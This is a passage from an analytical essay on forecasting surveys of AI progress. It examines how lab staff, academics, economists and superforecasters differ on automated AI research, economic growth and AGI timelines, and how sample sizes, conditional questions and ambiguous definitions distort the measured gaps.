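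These estimates assume that the gap is equally large on every question and that the lab staff on the panel are typical of their colleagues. The second assumption is doubtful. About 3.5% of the 1,640 people sampled as industry professionals completed a survey, compared with 8.5% of the 719 sampled as computer scientists. People at the ten labs whose models took the most computing power to train made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents in the first wave. The team weights these respondents up to 16% when calculating the overall medians, but this can't correct for differences between the lab researchers who joined the panel and those who didn't. The tests between groups are unweighted.

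Lab staff may also have skipped the questions on which they would differ most from academics. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists decline to answer some questions because they have inside information. If those panelists work at labs, which seems likely, the remaining answers come from people with less information, and the groups will look more alike than they are.

A larger sample of lab staff would solve part of this problem. With equal groups, it takes about 63 lab staff and 63 professors to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 175 of each to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

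### The questions closest to automated research

The first three waves covered subjects such as mathematics benchmarks, self-driving cars, electricity, drug discovery and AI companions. The closest they came to automated AI research was a set of three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, autonomous AI researchers can do years of research and development in weeks or months. The average expert put this scenario at 23%, the average superforecaster at 14% and the average member of the public at 26%. The scenario also includes prize-winning novels and robots that can do the housework in any home, so a panelist who was sure that AI would soon do AI research might still give it a low probability.

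METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study outside LEAP with a more relevant question, about AI speeding up its own development. The 8–20% range for a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute by 2029 comes from two medians in forecasts of this kind, 8% from superforecasters and 20% from experts. Researchers often measure effective compute by how well a model predicts text, but this overlooks improvements made after the main training, such as those behind reasoning models. METR therefore defined it by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of models. This event is much closer to what the labs forecast, but the published results compare experts with superforecasters, not people at labs with people at universities.

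Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was LEAP's own survey on AI research and development. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions on METR's time horizons and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The Forecasting Research Institute published medians for experts as a whole and, for some questions, for superforecasters and the public. A dash in the table marks a median missing from the institute's summary of that wave.

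| Wave | Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Best score on a set of hard programming problems, end of 2030 | 33% | – | – |
| 4 | Share of new hires at 15 top tech companies with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 | 7.8% | 10% | – |
| 4 | Value of top AI companies per employee, end of 2030 | $20 million | – | – |
| 4 | Three companies with five or fewer employees, each worth $10 billion | End of 2032 | End of 2033 | End of 2031 |
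| 4 | Capacity of very large data centres worldwide, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| 8 | Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 8 | Time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 8 | AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

In Wave 4, only the programming question concerns a skill used in AI research. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The other questions are about the possible effects of automation on companies. A tiny company might reach a $10 billion valuation because AI does its research or because investors are overexcited, and the forecast would count either case.

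Data-centre capacity is the clearest case of agreement. Experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts for 2030, and the experts' 92 GW fell within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62–108 GW. But forecasters could all start from the same published projection, and no equivalent exists for the date when an AI system will run a research programme.

The time-horizon questions in Wave 8 are closer to automated research, because the tasks are software tasks and eight hours is enough for a small engineering project. When panelists answered, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), all three groups expected it to at least double by the end of the year. They disagreed more about when it would reach eight hours, with forecasts from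 superforecasters and the public nine years apart. Superforecasters also expected it to reach eight hours two years earlier than experts did, although in the first three waves they had tended to expect less progress than experts. A gap between two groups can therefore reverse from one question to another, which is a reason not to infer the size or direction of a gap about automated research from a gap about self-driving cars.

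The AGI question is the only one of the eight in the table that would cover most of a researcher's job. The definition given to panelists requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI research is presumably one of those occupations, but such a system could still leave a tenth of the tasks to people, and those might include deciding what to work on.

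The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the two dates puts that at about 2057, but this is only an approximation because it combines medians from separate answers.

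In the latest survey of published AI researchers, the forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, yet its panel's date is about 15 years later. This may be partly because panelists were forecasting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it did. It may also be partly because economists and policy researchers make up more than half of LEAP's experts.

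## Do the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what would follow?

A lab researcher and a professor might agree on the year when an AI system will first complete a month-long research project, but disagree about whether AI progress would then speed up. Or they might agree that such a system would transform the field, but disagree about whether anyone will build it soon. If both only forecast how fast AI will be progressing in 2035, we can't tell from their answers which of these they disagree about.

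Conditional forecasts can show whether the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. Each person gives the probability that AI will reach a defined level of capability, then makes two conditional forecasts of an outcome, one assuming that AI reaches that level and one assuming that it doesn't. A consistent forecaster's overall forecast of the outcome is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case.

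In an invented example, the capability is an AI system that can do month-long research projects by 2030, and the outcome is a tripling in the speed of AI progress by 2035. The table shows two ways the same gap between lab staff and academics could arise.

| | Chance of the capability | Chance of tripling with it | Chance of tripling without it | Overall chance of tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement about capability** | | | | |
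| Lab staff | 60% | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| Academics | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| **Disagreement about consequences** | | | | |
| Lab staff | 40% | 70% | 5% | 31% |
| Academics | 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% |

For the lab staff in the top row, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. The groups' overall forecasts differ by 18 points in both halves of the table. In the top half, their conditional forecasts are identical, and they differ overall only because they give the capability different probabilities. That disagreement will end by 2030, when both groups will be at 50% or both will be at 5%. In the bottom half, the arrival of the capability would widen the gap to 45 points, with lab staff at 70% and academics at 25%.

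A shared definition of a capability can clear up a misunderstanding about what AI will be able to do, but people may still disagree about what the capability would lead to.

### Economists and people who work on AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues compared conditional forecasts from five groups. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

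The academics in this study are economists, not machine-learning researchers. Only 24 of the 69 work on the economics of AI, and nearly all the others study growth and technological change. They are well placed to judge how capable AI would affect the economy but have no special knowledge of how soon it will arrive. The recruitment rules also allowed economists in government and industry, so a few may not be academics.

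The industry group is an equally loose match for lab staff. The team recruited from the developers of leading language models and from up to 30 heavily funded AI companies, and received 30 completed surveys from about 2,200 invitations. For most of the analysis, it combined the 27 people who met its criteria with the 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so nearly half of that group works at think tanks or similar organisations.

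The survey took eight hours on average, and participants received background data and resolution criteria for each forecast. The team paid experts by the hour and gave prizes for the best written reasoning, not for accuracy, so the study, unlike LEAP, had no proper scoring rule.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Every participant read the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They resemble the scenarios in LEAP.

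| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid, incremental advances | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer does better than AI |
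| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | Wash up, and fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

A capability counted only if AI could match human professionals' reliability at no more than the cost of a professional's time. Participants were told to ignore whether anyone would use the capability. For each scenario, they then gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose it most often as the best match. The table shows the average probabilities.

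| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists and AI experts differ by about two percentage points at most, but the differences within each group are much larger. For example, a quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

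Two features of the question may have made the groups look more alike than they are. As in LEAP, participants started from the same figures, here the average answers that 361 experts had given to a similar question in June 2025, which included 22.3% for the rapid scenario. The scenarios also have no option below "slow", in which AI already does half of the eight-hour software jobs. A professor who expects AI to stall and one who expects steady, modest gains would both put their probability on "slow", so their answers would look the same.

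### Similar odds, different consequences

Participants forecast US economic outcomes overall and for each scenario. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and of the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). In each cell, the first number is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast assuming rapid AI progress.

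| Group | GDP growth, 2025–29 | GDP growth, 2045–49 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

Overall, the groups' forecasts for the next few years are almost identical. The largest gap is in their forecasts of economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, where economists predict 3.5% a year and AI experts predict 5.3%. The economy would double in about 20 years at the economists' rate and about 13 at the AI experts' rate. The 95% confidence intervals are 3.0–4.0% for economists and 3.5–7.0% for AI experts, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 1.8 points.

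As in the invented example, each group's growth forecasts can be weighted by its scenario probabilities. The median forecasts for 2045–49 in the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% for economists and 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% for AI experts. The weighted averages are 2.6% and 3.7%, a gap of about 1.1 points. If the economists kept their growth forecasts but adopted the AI experts' probabilities, their average would rise by only 0.02 points. If the AI experts adopted the economists' probabilities, their average would fall by 0.04 points. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from different views of the consequences. The calculation is crude because it mixes averages with medians, and it exaggerates the gap, since the two groups' own overall forecasts were only half a point apart. But the scenario probabilities are too similar to explain much of a gap of any size.

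Economists expected fairly modest effects even from AI that can compress years of research into weeks. In their written reasoning, they most often said that economies take decades to absorb technologies such as electricity and the personal computer. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. But AI experts saw the same charts, so the charts alone don't explain why the two groups differ.

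### Where individual forecasters disagree

People within a group can also disagree about capability or consequences. In 2025, Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, combined the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. Two parts measure forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and what the outcome would be in that scenario. The other two measure disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is and what outcome to expect from it.

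The team's appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. The part due to disagreement about capability follows from a short formula:

Variance from disagreement about capability = variance of the forecasters' probabilities × (difference in expected outcome between scenarios)²

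The two probabilities are each 15 points from their average of 25%, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. The combined growth forecast is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. A's view counts for more in the rapid scenario because A gives that scenario the higher probability. The two forecasts differ by 5.36 points, so disagreement about capability contributes 0.0225 × 5.36², or about 0.65, to a total variance of about 6.05. That is 11% of the total, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for another 3%.

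The survey's real forecasters showed the opposite pattern.

| Share of total variance | Economists, GDP growth to 2030 | AI experts, GDP growth to 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 | AI experts, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
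| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham's argument, forecasters disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. The table supports this, but economists could still disagree substantially about how likely rapid progress is. The formula behind the 0.3% multiplies that disagreement by the squared difference in outcomes, and for growth to 2030 the difference is only about one percentage point. If economists' probabilities varied as much as those of A and B, disagreement about capability would still account for only about 1% of the variance. Disagreement about capability would matter more for an outcome that depended heavily on AI, such as the speed of AI research.

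The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about the chance of rapid progress. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about consequences rather than capability. A rough estimate, based on the spread of economists' answers and the 0.6-point difference between their growth forecasts for the two scenarios, is that this misclassifies about 2% of the total variance. Correcting for it would still leave disagreement about consequences several times larger than disagreement about capability.

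A simpler comparison in the appendix supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than the median participant did not expect it to have larger effects. Their median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress was 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for the other economists.

### The same questions in LEAP

LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, and the appendix compares their answers with those from the original survey. The comparison adds computer scientists, the group closest to academic machine-learning researchers. The table shows medians, so its probabilities for the original survey differ from the averages above.

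| Group | People, original survey | People, LEAP | Chance of rapid progress, original survey | Chance of rapid progress, LEAP | GDP growth 2045–49 if rapid, original survey | GDP growth 2045–49 if rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 54 | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 126 | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 51 | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
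| Superforecasters | 38 | 55 | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability in LEAP and 10% in the original survey. That 10-point difference is larger than the difference between economists and AI experts within either survey. It may be because the surveys sampled different people, or because many of the original participants answered months earlier. Either way, comparing one group from one survey with another group from the other could create or hide a gap. For example, the AI experts in the original survey and the computer scientists in LEAP both gave 15%, but the AI experts in LEAP gave 23%.

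That 8-point gap between AI experts and computer scientists in LEAP is in the direction the interviews with lab staff and academics would suggest. The medians probably exaggerate the difference, because the groups' 25th percentiles are only 2 points apart (12% and 10%) and their 75th percentiles 5 points apart (30% and 25%). The AI experts again include policy researchers, so the data don't show how lab staff alone would have answered.

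Computer scientists' forecasts of AI's consequences were much closer to those of AI experts than to those of economists. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median computer scientist expected annual growth of 5.5% in the late 2040s, compared with 6.0% for AI experts and 4.0% for economists. Computer scientists expected faster growth to 2030 than AI experts did (5.0% against 4.0%) and a lower participation rate in 2030 (57.4% against 59.0%).

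Academics in the original survey seem to expect much less from advanced AI than company staff do, but with computer scientists included, the gap looks more like one between economists and people who work on AI, wherever they are employed. The survey therefore doesn't show that machine-learning professors and lab staff disagree about AI's economic effects, and the LEAP data suggest that any such disagreement is probably small.

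### Would automated research speed up AI?

GDP and employment are only distantly related to automated AI research. A more direct consequence would be faster progress in AI itself, which METR studied with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot published in August 2025. The participants were 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Of the experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had research experience in machine learning. All had some experience of forecasting AI trends. METR's account doesn't include their employers, so the pilot can't compare lab staff with academics.

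The main question was whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. If a new model used twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms made each unit of that power twice as effective, effective compute would have grown fourfold. Both groups thought a much faster increase in physical computing power was unlikely, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training.

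Participants then repeated the forecast under different hypothetical evaluation results. RE-Bench, which appears in the table, is a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day.

| Assumed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI does better than humans on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
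| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

Assuming that AI could do the month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR took this to mean that seeing AI do them would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. If so, the two groups mainly disagree about whether AI will be able to do the projects, as in the top half of the invented table.

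But almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters. If a single consistent forecaster gives an outcome an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance after some event, they must give that event a probability of at most 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. The superforecasters' answers therefore fit the view that the projects are less likely than not but would be important. The experts' answers barely changed, which would make sense if they were already almost certain of the result or if they thought it had little bearing on acceleration. The medians can't show which explanation is correct.

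The RE-Bench condition had little effect because many participants already expected AI to reach the top of the benchmark's scale by 2027. One called superhuman AI coding "essentially the baseline scenario". A condition can show where two groups disagree only if at least one of them is unsure that it will happen, and both groups are often already confident that AI will succeed at tasks that are easy to judge.

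Experts thought the rate of progress would more likely than not triple if AI replaced human researchers, the highest level of automation. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. They doubted both that AI would replace researchers and that this would triple the rate of progress, perhaps because computing power would still limit the number of experiments. Two groups could therefore agree about the effect of month-long projects but disagree about the effect of full automation.

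Forecasts of the effects on society differed even more. Participants considered four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, but did not close the gap. Doubling forecasts of 0.4% and 18%, for example, would widen the gap from about 18 percentage points to 35.

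### How much can 18 people show?

With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers, so one person's change of mind can move it noticeably. If the eight were a random sample of a larger population, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would contain that population's median about 93% of the time. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude (0.01% versus 10%, for example), so that range could cover almost every plausible opinion. By the formula used for LEAP's subgroups, a comparison of groups of 8 and 10 would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The experts also weren't a random sample, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general.

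The fall in the gap from 12 points to 2.5 is therefore a promising hint. The same people answered with and without the condition, which removes one source of error, but replacing a few participants could have changed the pattern.

METR wanted to investigate the disagreement about society before repeating the study with a larger and more representative sample, but there seems to be no published repeat. LEAP's fourth wave had a much larger panel, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published results don't include forecasts of how much faster AI would progress if it could do a researcher's job. Asking lab staff and machine-learning academics the pilot's conditional questions would show which half of the invented table describes them.

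## Do both groups read a shared definition the same way?

METR's conditional questions would be informative only if lab staff and academics pictured the same thing when they read "month-long research projects". Identical wording doesn't ensure this. LEAP's panelists all receive the same definitions and resolution criteria, yet some have forecast different events. On one question, LEAP's researchers reported the answers as something other than what they had asked for.

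### What counts as substantial help?

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems covers problems that AI solves or "substantially" helps to solve. Under Murphy and colleagues' definition of substantial assistance, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must report a solution found either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field then vote on whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

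In their written explanations, panelists who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up of joint work by people and AI. Those who gave low probabilities tended to read the phrase narrowly, and one cited the requirement that the work could not have happened without AI. Suppose an AI system searches the literature and checks each step of a proof, saving a team of mathematicians two years. This counts under the broad reading but probably not under the written criteria, because the team would eventually have finished the proof without AI.

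Panelists also seem to have read the deadline differently. Many low forecasters thought a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only award so far took more than seven. On that reading, a "yes" for 2027 required a published proof by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. But the criteria mention only a report that someone has found a solution, which could come well before any award.

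It is hard to tell how much of the wide spread in forecasts comes from these readings, because high and low forecasters also disagreed about facts, such as whether current AI systems can produce new mathematical ideas. A generous reading of a phrase may also be a result of optimism rather than its cause. Murphy and colleagues compared the explanations of high and low forecasters, not those of company staff and academics, but the expert groups gave similar forecasts on this question, so both readings were probably common in all of them.

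### A question the team dropped

Murphy and colleagues excluded a simpler-sounding LEAP question from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways, even though the team vets its questions extensively. Panelists forecast the percentage of weekly instructional hours that pupils in American schools would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. One possible source of confusion is whether children are "using" AI when they fill in a paper worksheet that their teacher wrote with it.

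The written explanations probably helped the team notice the problem. Experts wrote an average of 92 words per forecast, enough to reveal some misreadings, but a panelist who misunderstands a question is hard to spot if they give a plausible number and a short explanation.

Careful panelists can also take different baseline figures from the same page. For a question about employment, which wasn't part of the comparison between expert groups, the team stated that blue-collar jobs had grown by 2.67% in a year. But its table of the underlying figures gave the 2024 total as 4,530,000 jobs instead of 4,178,000, so a panelist who calculated growth from the table would have found about 11%.

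### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most instructive case is its question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

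Two forecasters who answer "52" and "84" about the same election may agree completely, because one may be giving a candidate's share of the vote and the other the candidate's chance of winning. In an example from *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a candidate has a forecast vote share of 52% with a standard error of 2 points. That is one standard error above the 50% needed to win, which on a bell curve gives an 84% chance of winning.

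Critics made the same point about LEAP soon after the paper came out. A forecaster should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think that scenario is.

In an invented example, an engineer and a professor both answer 23% for the rapid scenario.

| | What they expect in December 2030 | Predicted vote share | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
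|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | An ambiguous picture, in which 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | 23% | About 0% |
| Professor | A 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will | 23% | 23% |

The two expect very different things, but the survey would record perfect agreement. The original reporting would be correct only if forecasters expected the panel to vote unanimously, as the professor does.

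Panelists may also have chosen their answers in different ways. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable intelligence explosion, and otherwise a stall, could answer 100%, the most likely vote share. Their expected vote share is 51%, which is the better answer under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses for forecasts of a single number. The instructions also told panelists to select the scenario that "best represents your views", so some may have reported their own opinion rather than a prediction about their colleagues.

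The institute corrected the paper in response to the criticism, and the paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but the figure can't be converted into a probability because panelists never gave one.

Karger and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey of economists and AI experts by asking directly for a probability. But the 22.3% they showed participants for the rapid scenario dates from June 2025, the month LEAP began, so it was probably a predicted vote share. If so, participants who anchored on it started from the answer to a different question.

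### Letting a later panel decide

Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with published data or independent experts. No dataset can show which of three scenarios is closest to reality, so they will settle that question by asking the panel in December 2030, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" The Forecasting Research Institute later took a similar approach to AGI, asking panelists to forecast when most of the panel would agree that it exists.

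A panel can judge things that a benchmark can't, such as whether an AI system's research ideas are any good. A later panel vote is therefore attractive for questions about automated research, but it leaves several things unresolved.

One uncertainty is who will vote. In the first wave, Murphy and colleagues told panelists that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy researchers. In the second wave, the figures were 30%, 20%, 15% and 35%. Suppose 40% of computer scientists and industry experts choose "rapid" in 2030, but only 10% of the others do. The vote share would be 26.5% with the first panel and 23.5% with the second, so the change in membership makes little difference. The AGI question extends much further into the future. The median expert's 75% date is 2065, and a panelist who is 35 then won't be born until 2030.

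How voters will weigh a mixed result matters more. AI might compress years of research into weeks and still be unable to wash the dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. The rapid scenario includes both abilities. The instructions acknowledge that some abilities may advance faster than others, but each voter has to decide how much each one counts. A lab researcher who is confident about automated research and doubtful about robots must guess how an economist will weigh the two.

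People also disagree about whether a scenario describes today's AI. One of the LEAP paper's authors has said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while a critic of the question thought that scenario was close to AGI. If informed people can't agree on this now, they will probably disagree about the systems of 2030 too.

Asking people to predict a panel's vote also tends to pull their forecasts together. Suppose an engineer expects AGI in 2032 and thinks outsiders will take five years to accept it, while a professor expects it in 2037 and thinks everyone will recognise it at once. Both would predict that a panel will recognise AGI in 2037, which hides their five-year disagreement about when it will arrive. This could happen whenever lab staff forecast the opinion of a panel made up mostly of outsiders. Three of the 14 questions behind LEAP's comparison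 of expert groups depend on how panelists will vote. They cover the scenarios, AI's cognitive limitations and the barriers to its adoption.

### Precise questions about the wrong thing

Benchmarks are much easier to judge. For the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the LEAP team will use the score published by Epoch AI, which runs it. The team still needed rules for what to do if Epoch changed the problems, stopped reporting scores or found that a model had seen the problems during training. With those rules, a lab researcher and an academic can forecast the same number.

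The number is only a proxy for what they disagree about. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that concrete red lines become decoupled from the risk, and called this "an inherent struggle". A lab researcher similarly objected that AI might pass a threshold that sounds alarming today and it would turn out to be no big deal.

Field and colleagues also asked participants which milestones or evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 interviews covered this. Their answers range from events that are easy to check to events that would settle the argument.

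| Milestone | Could outsiders check it? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library | Yes, by testing the code | Engineering skill |
| AI reaches a time horizon of 40 hours | Yes, on a fixed set of tasks | Ability to finish long tasks with clear goals |
| AI trains a model autonomously | Yes, if the lab publishes the details | One successful project |
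| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | With difficulty, because research output is hard to measure | A large effect on the whole process |
| Labs no longer need researchers | Only with information about how the labs work | Full automation |

Suppose lab staff and academics both give an 80% chance that AI will reach the 40-hour horizon by a certain date. Lab staff think a system with that horizon would have a 60% chance of running a research programme within two years, while academics put that chance at 10%. Their milestone forecasts are identical, but lab staff give a 48% chance that both events happen and academics give 8%. A forecasting survey therefore needs to include questions about both the milestone and the chance that a system reaching it would go on to run research.

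Vague definitions stay closer to the original concern, but people interpret them differently. The interviewers took the acronym ASARA, short for AI systems for AI R&D automation, from Eth's essay but defined it more broadly. A participant who knew the essay might easily have kept Eth's stricter meaning in mind.

Field and colleagues found that participants used terms such as "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways, although two disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Participants still differed greatly about when and how quickly such an event would happen, so at least some of their disagreement was probably about the future rather than the vocabulary. However, people can share a rough idea of an intelligence explosion and still disagree about whether a particular system has started one.

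### The labs' own definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish definitions for tracking their own progress. These are closer to automated research than a mathematics score is, but neither company's definitions are ready to use as forecasting questions.

To forecast when another company will have its own version of OpenAI's "automated research intern", an academic would need to know which tasks count, how often the system must succeed, and how much help it may receive. OpenAI's figures on human intervention show why the amount of help matters. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and a human intervenes in 33 of those successes. The success rate is 60% if assisted successes count and 27% if they don't, so the rule on help determines whether the system passes a 50% threshold.

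OpenAI's condition that the tasks be "well-defined" also needs a rule for what counts. If a researcher spends a day specifying a task that would have taken three days to do, the system saves at most two days. A lab researcher who writes such specifications every week may have a good sense of what the phrase covers, while a professor may picture a homework exercise or an open problem in a grant proposal.

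In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, whether a task is level 4 ("leads") or level 5 depends on how much a human is still involved. An academic would need to know how to classify a task when the human glances at the result and clicks "approve". Some raters might choose level 4 because a person approved the work, and others level 5 because that person did almost nothing.

The academic would also need to know how the index weights different tasks. Suppose a lab does 100 tasks in a month, of which 20 are debugging, and AI leads all the debugging. Debugging then takes so little staff time that the lab does 60 debugging tasks the next month, plus the same 80 other tasks. The share of tasks that AI leads has risen from 20% to 43%, although AI has not taken over any new kind of work. Measured by staff time, AI leads only 7% of the second month's work (6 of 86 hours) if each of the other tasks takes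 an hour and supervising each debugging task takes six minutes. A forecast of "50% by 2028" could therefore be bold or cautious, depending on the weights.

The two companies' definitions also differ in that OpenAI's sets a threshold for a system to qualify as an intern, while Anthropic's measures a share of work that can rise or fall each month. Readers therefore can't tell from the intern announcement and Anthropic's 26% for August which company has automated more of its research. Both definitions leave people in charge of the work, so forecasts based on them would reveal little about whether AI will choose its own research questions.

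Someone has to decide when a company has met its definition. If a forecasting question about OpenAI's automated AI researcher resolved on OpenAI's own announcement, panelists would have to predict how the company would describe its system as well as what the system could do. The question would be better if independent judges with access to the tasks and success rates resolved it.

### Which way does each flaw push the gap?

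Different readings of a definition can create a gap between the groups' forecasts or hide one. The table shows two invented cases in which some people read a definition broadly and the rest read it narrowly.

| | Forecast if read broadly | Forecast if read narrowly | Share who read it broadly | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False disagreement** | | | | |
| Lab staff | 80% | 30% | 70% | 65% |
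| Academics | 80% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| **False agreement** | | | | |
| Lab staff | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Academics | 70% | 20% | 70% | 55% |

In the top half, the groups agree about the future under either reading, but their averages are 20 points apart. In the bottom half, lab staff are 20 points more optimistic under either reading, but the averages are identical. It isn't obvious which half is more realistic, because lab staff might read "substantial help" broadly, since AI already helps them every day, or narrowly, since such help now seems ordinary to them.

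Even if the same share of each group reads the question broadly, the mix of readings makes a real gap between the groups harder to detect. Suppose lab staff give forecasts 8 points higher than academics under either reading, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points when everyone reads the question the same way. The gap is then about 0.53 standard deviations, which a comparison with about 55 people in each group would usually detect. If half of each group reads the question broadly and gives forecasts 50 points higher, the standard deviation within each group rises to about 29 points. The same 8-point gap is then only about 0.27 standard deviations, and detecting it as reliably takes about 210 people in each group.

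| Flaw | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
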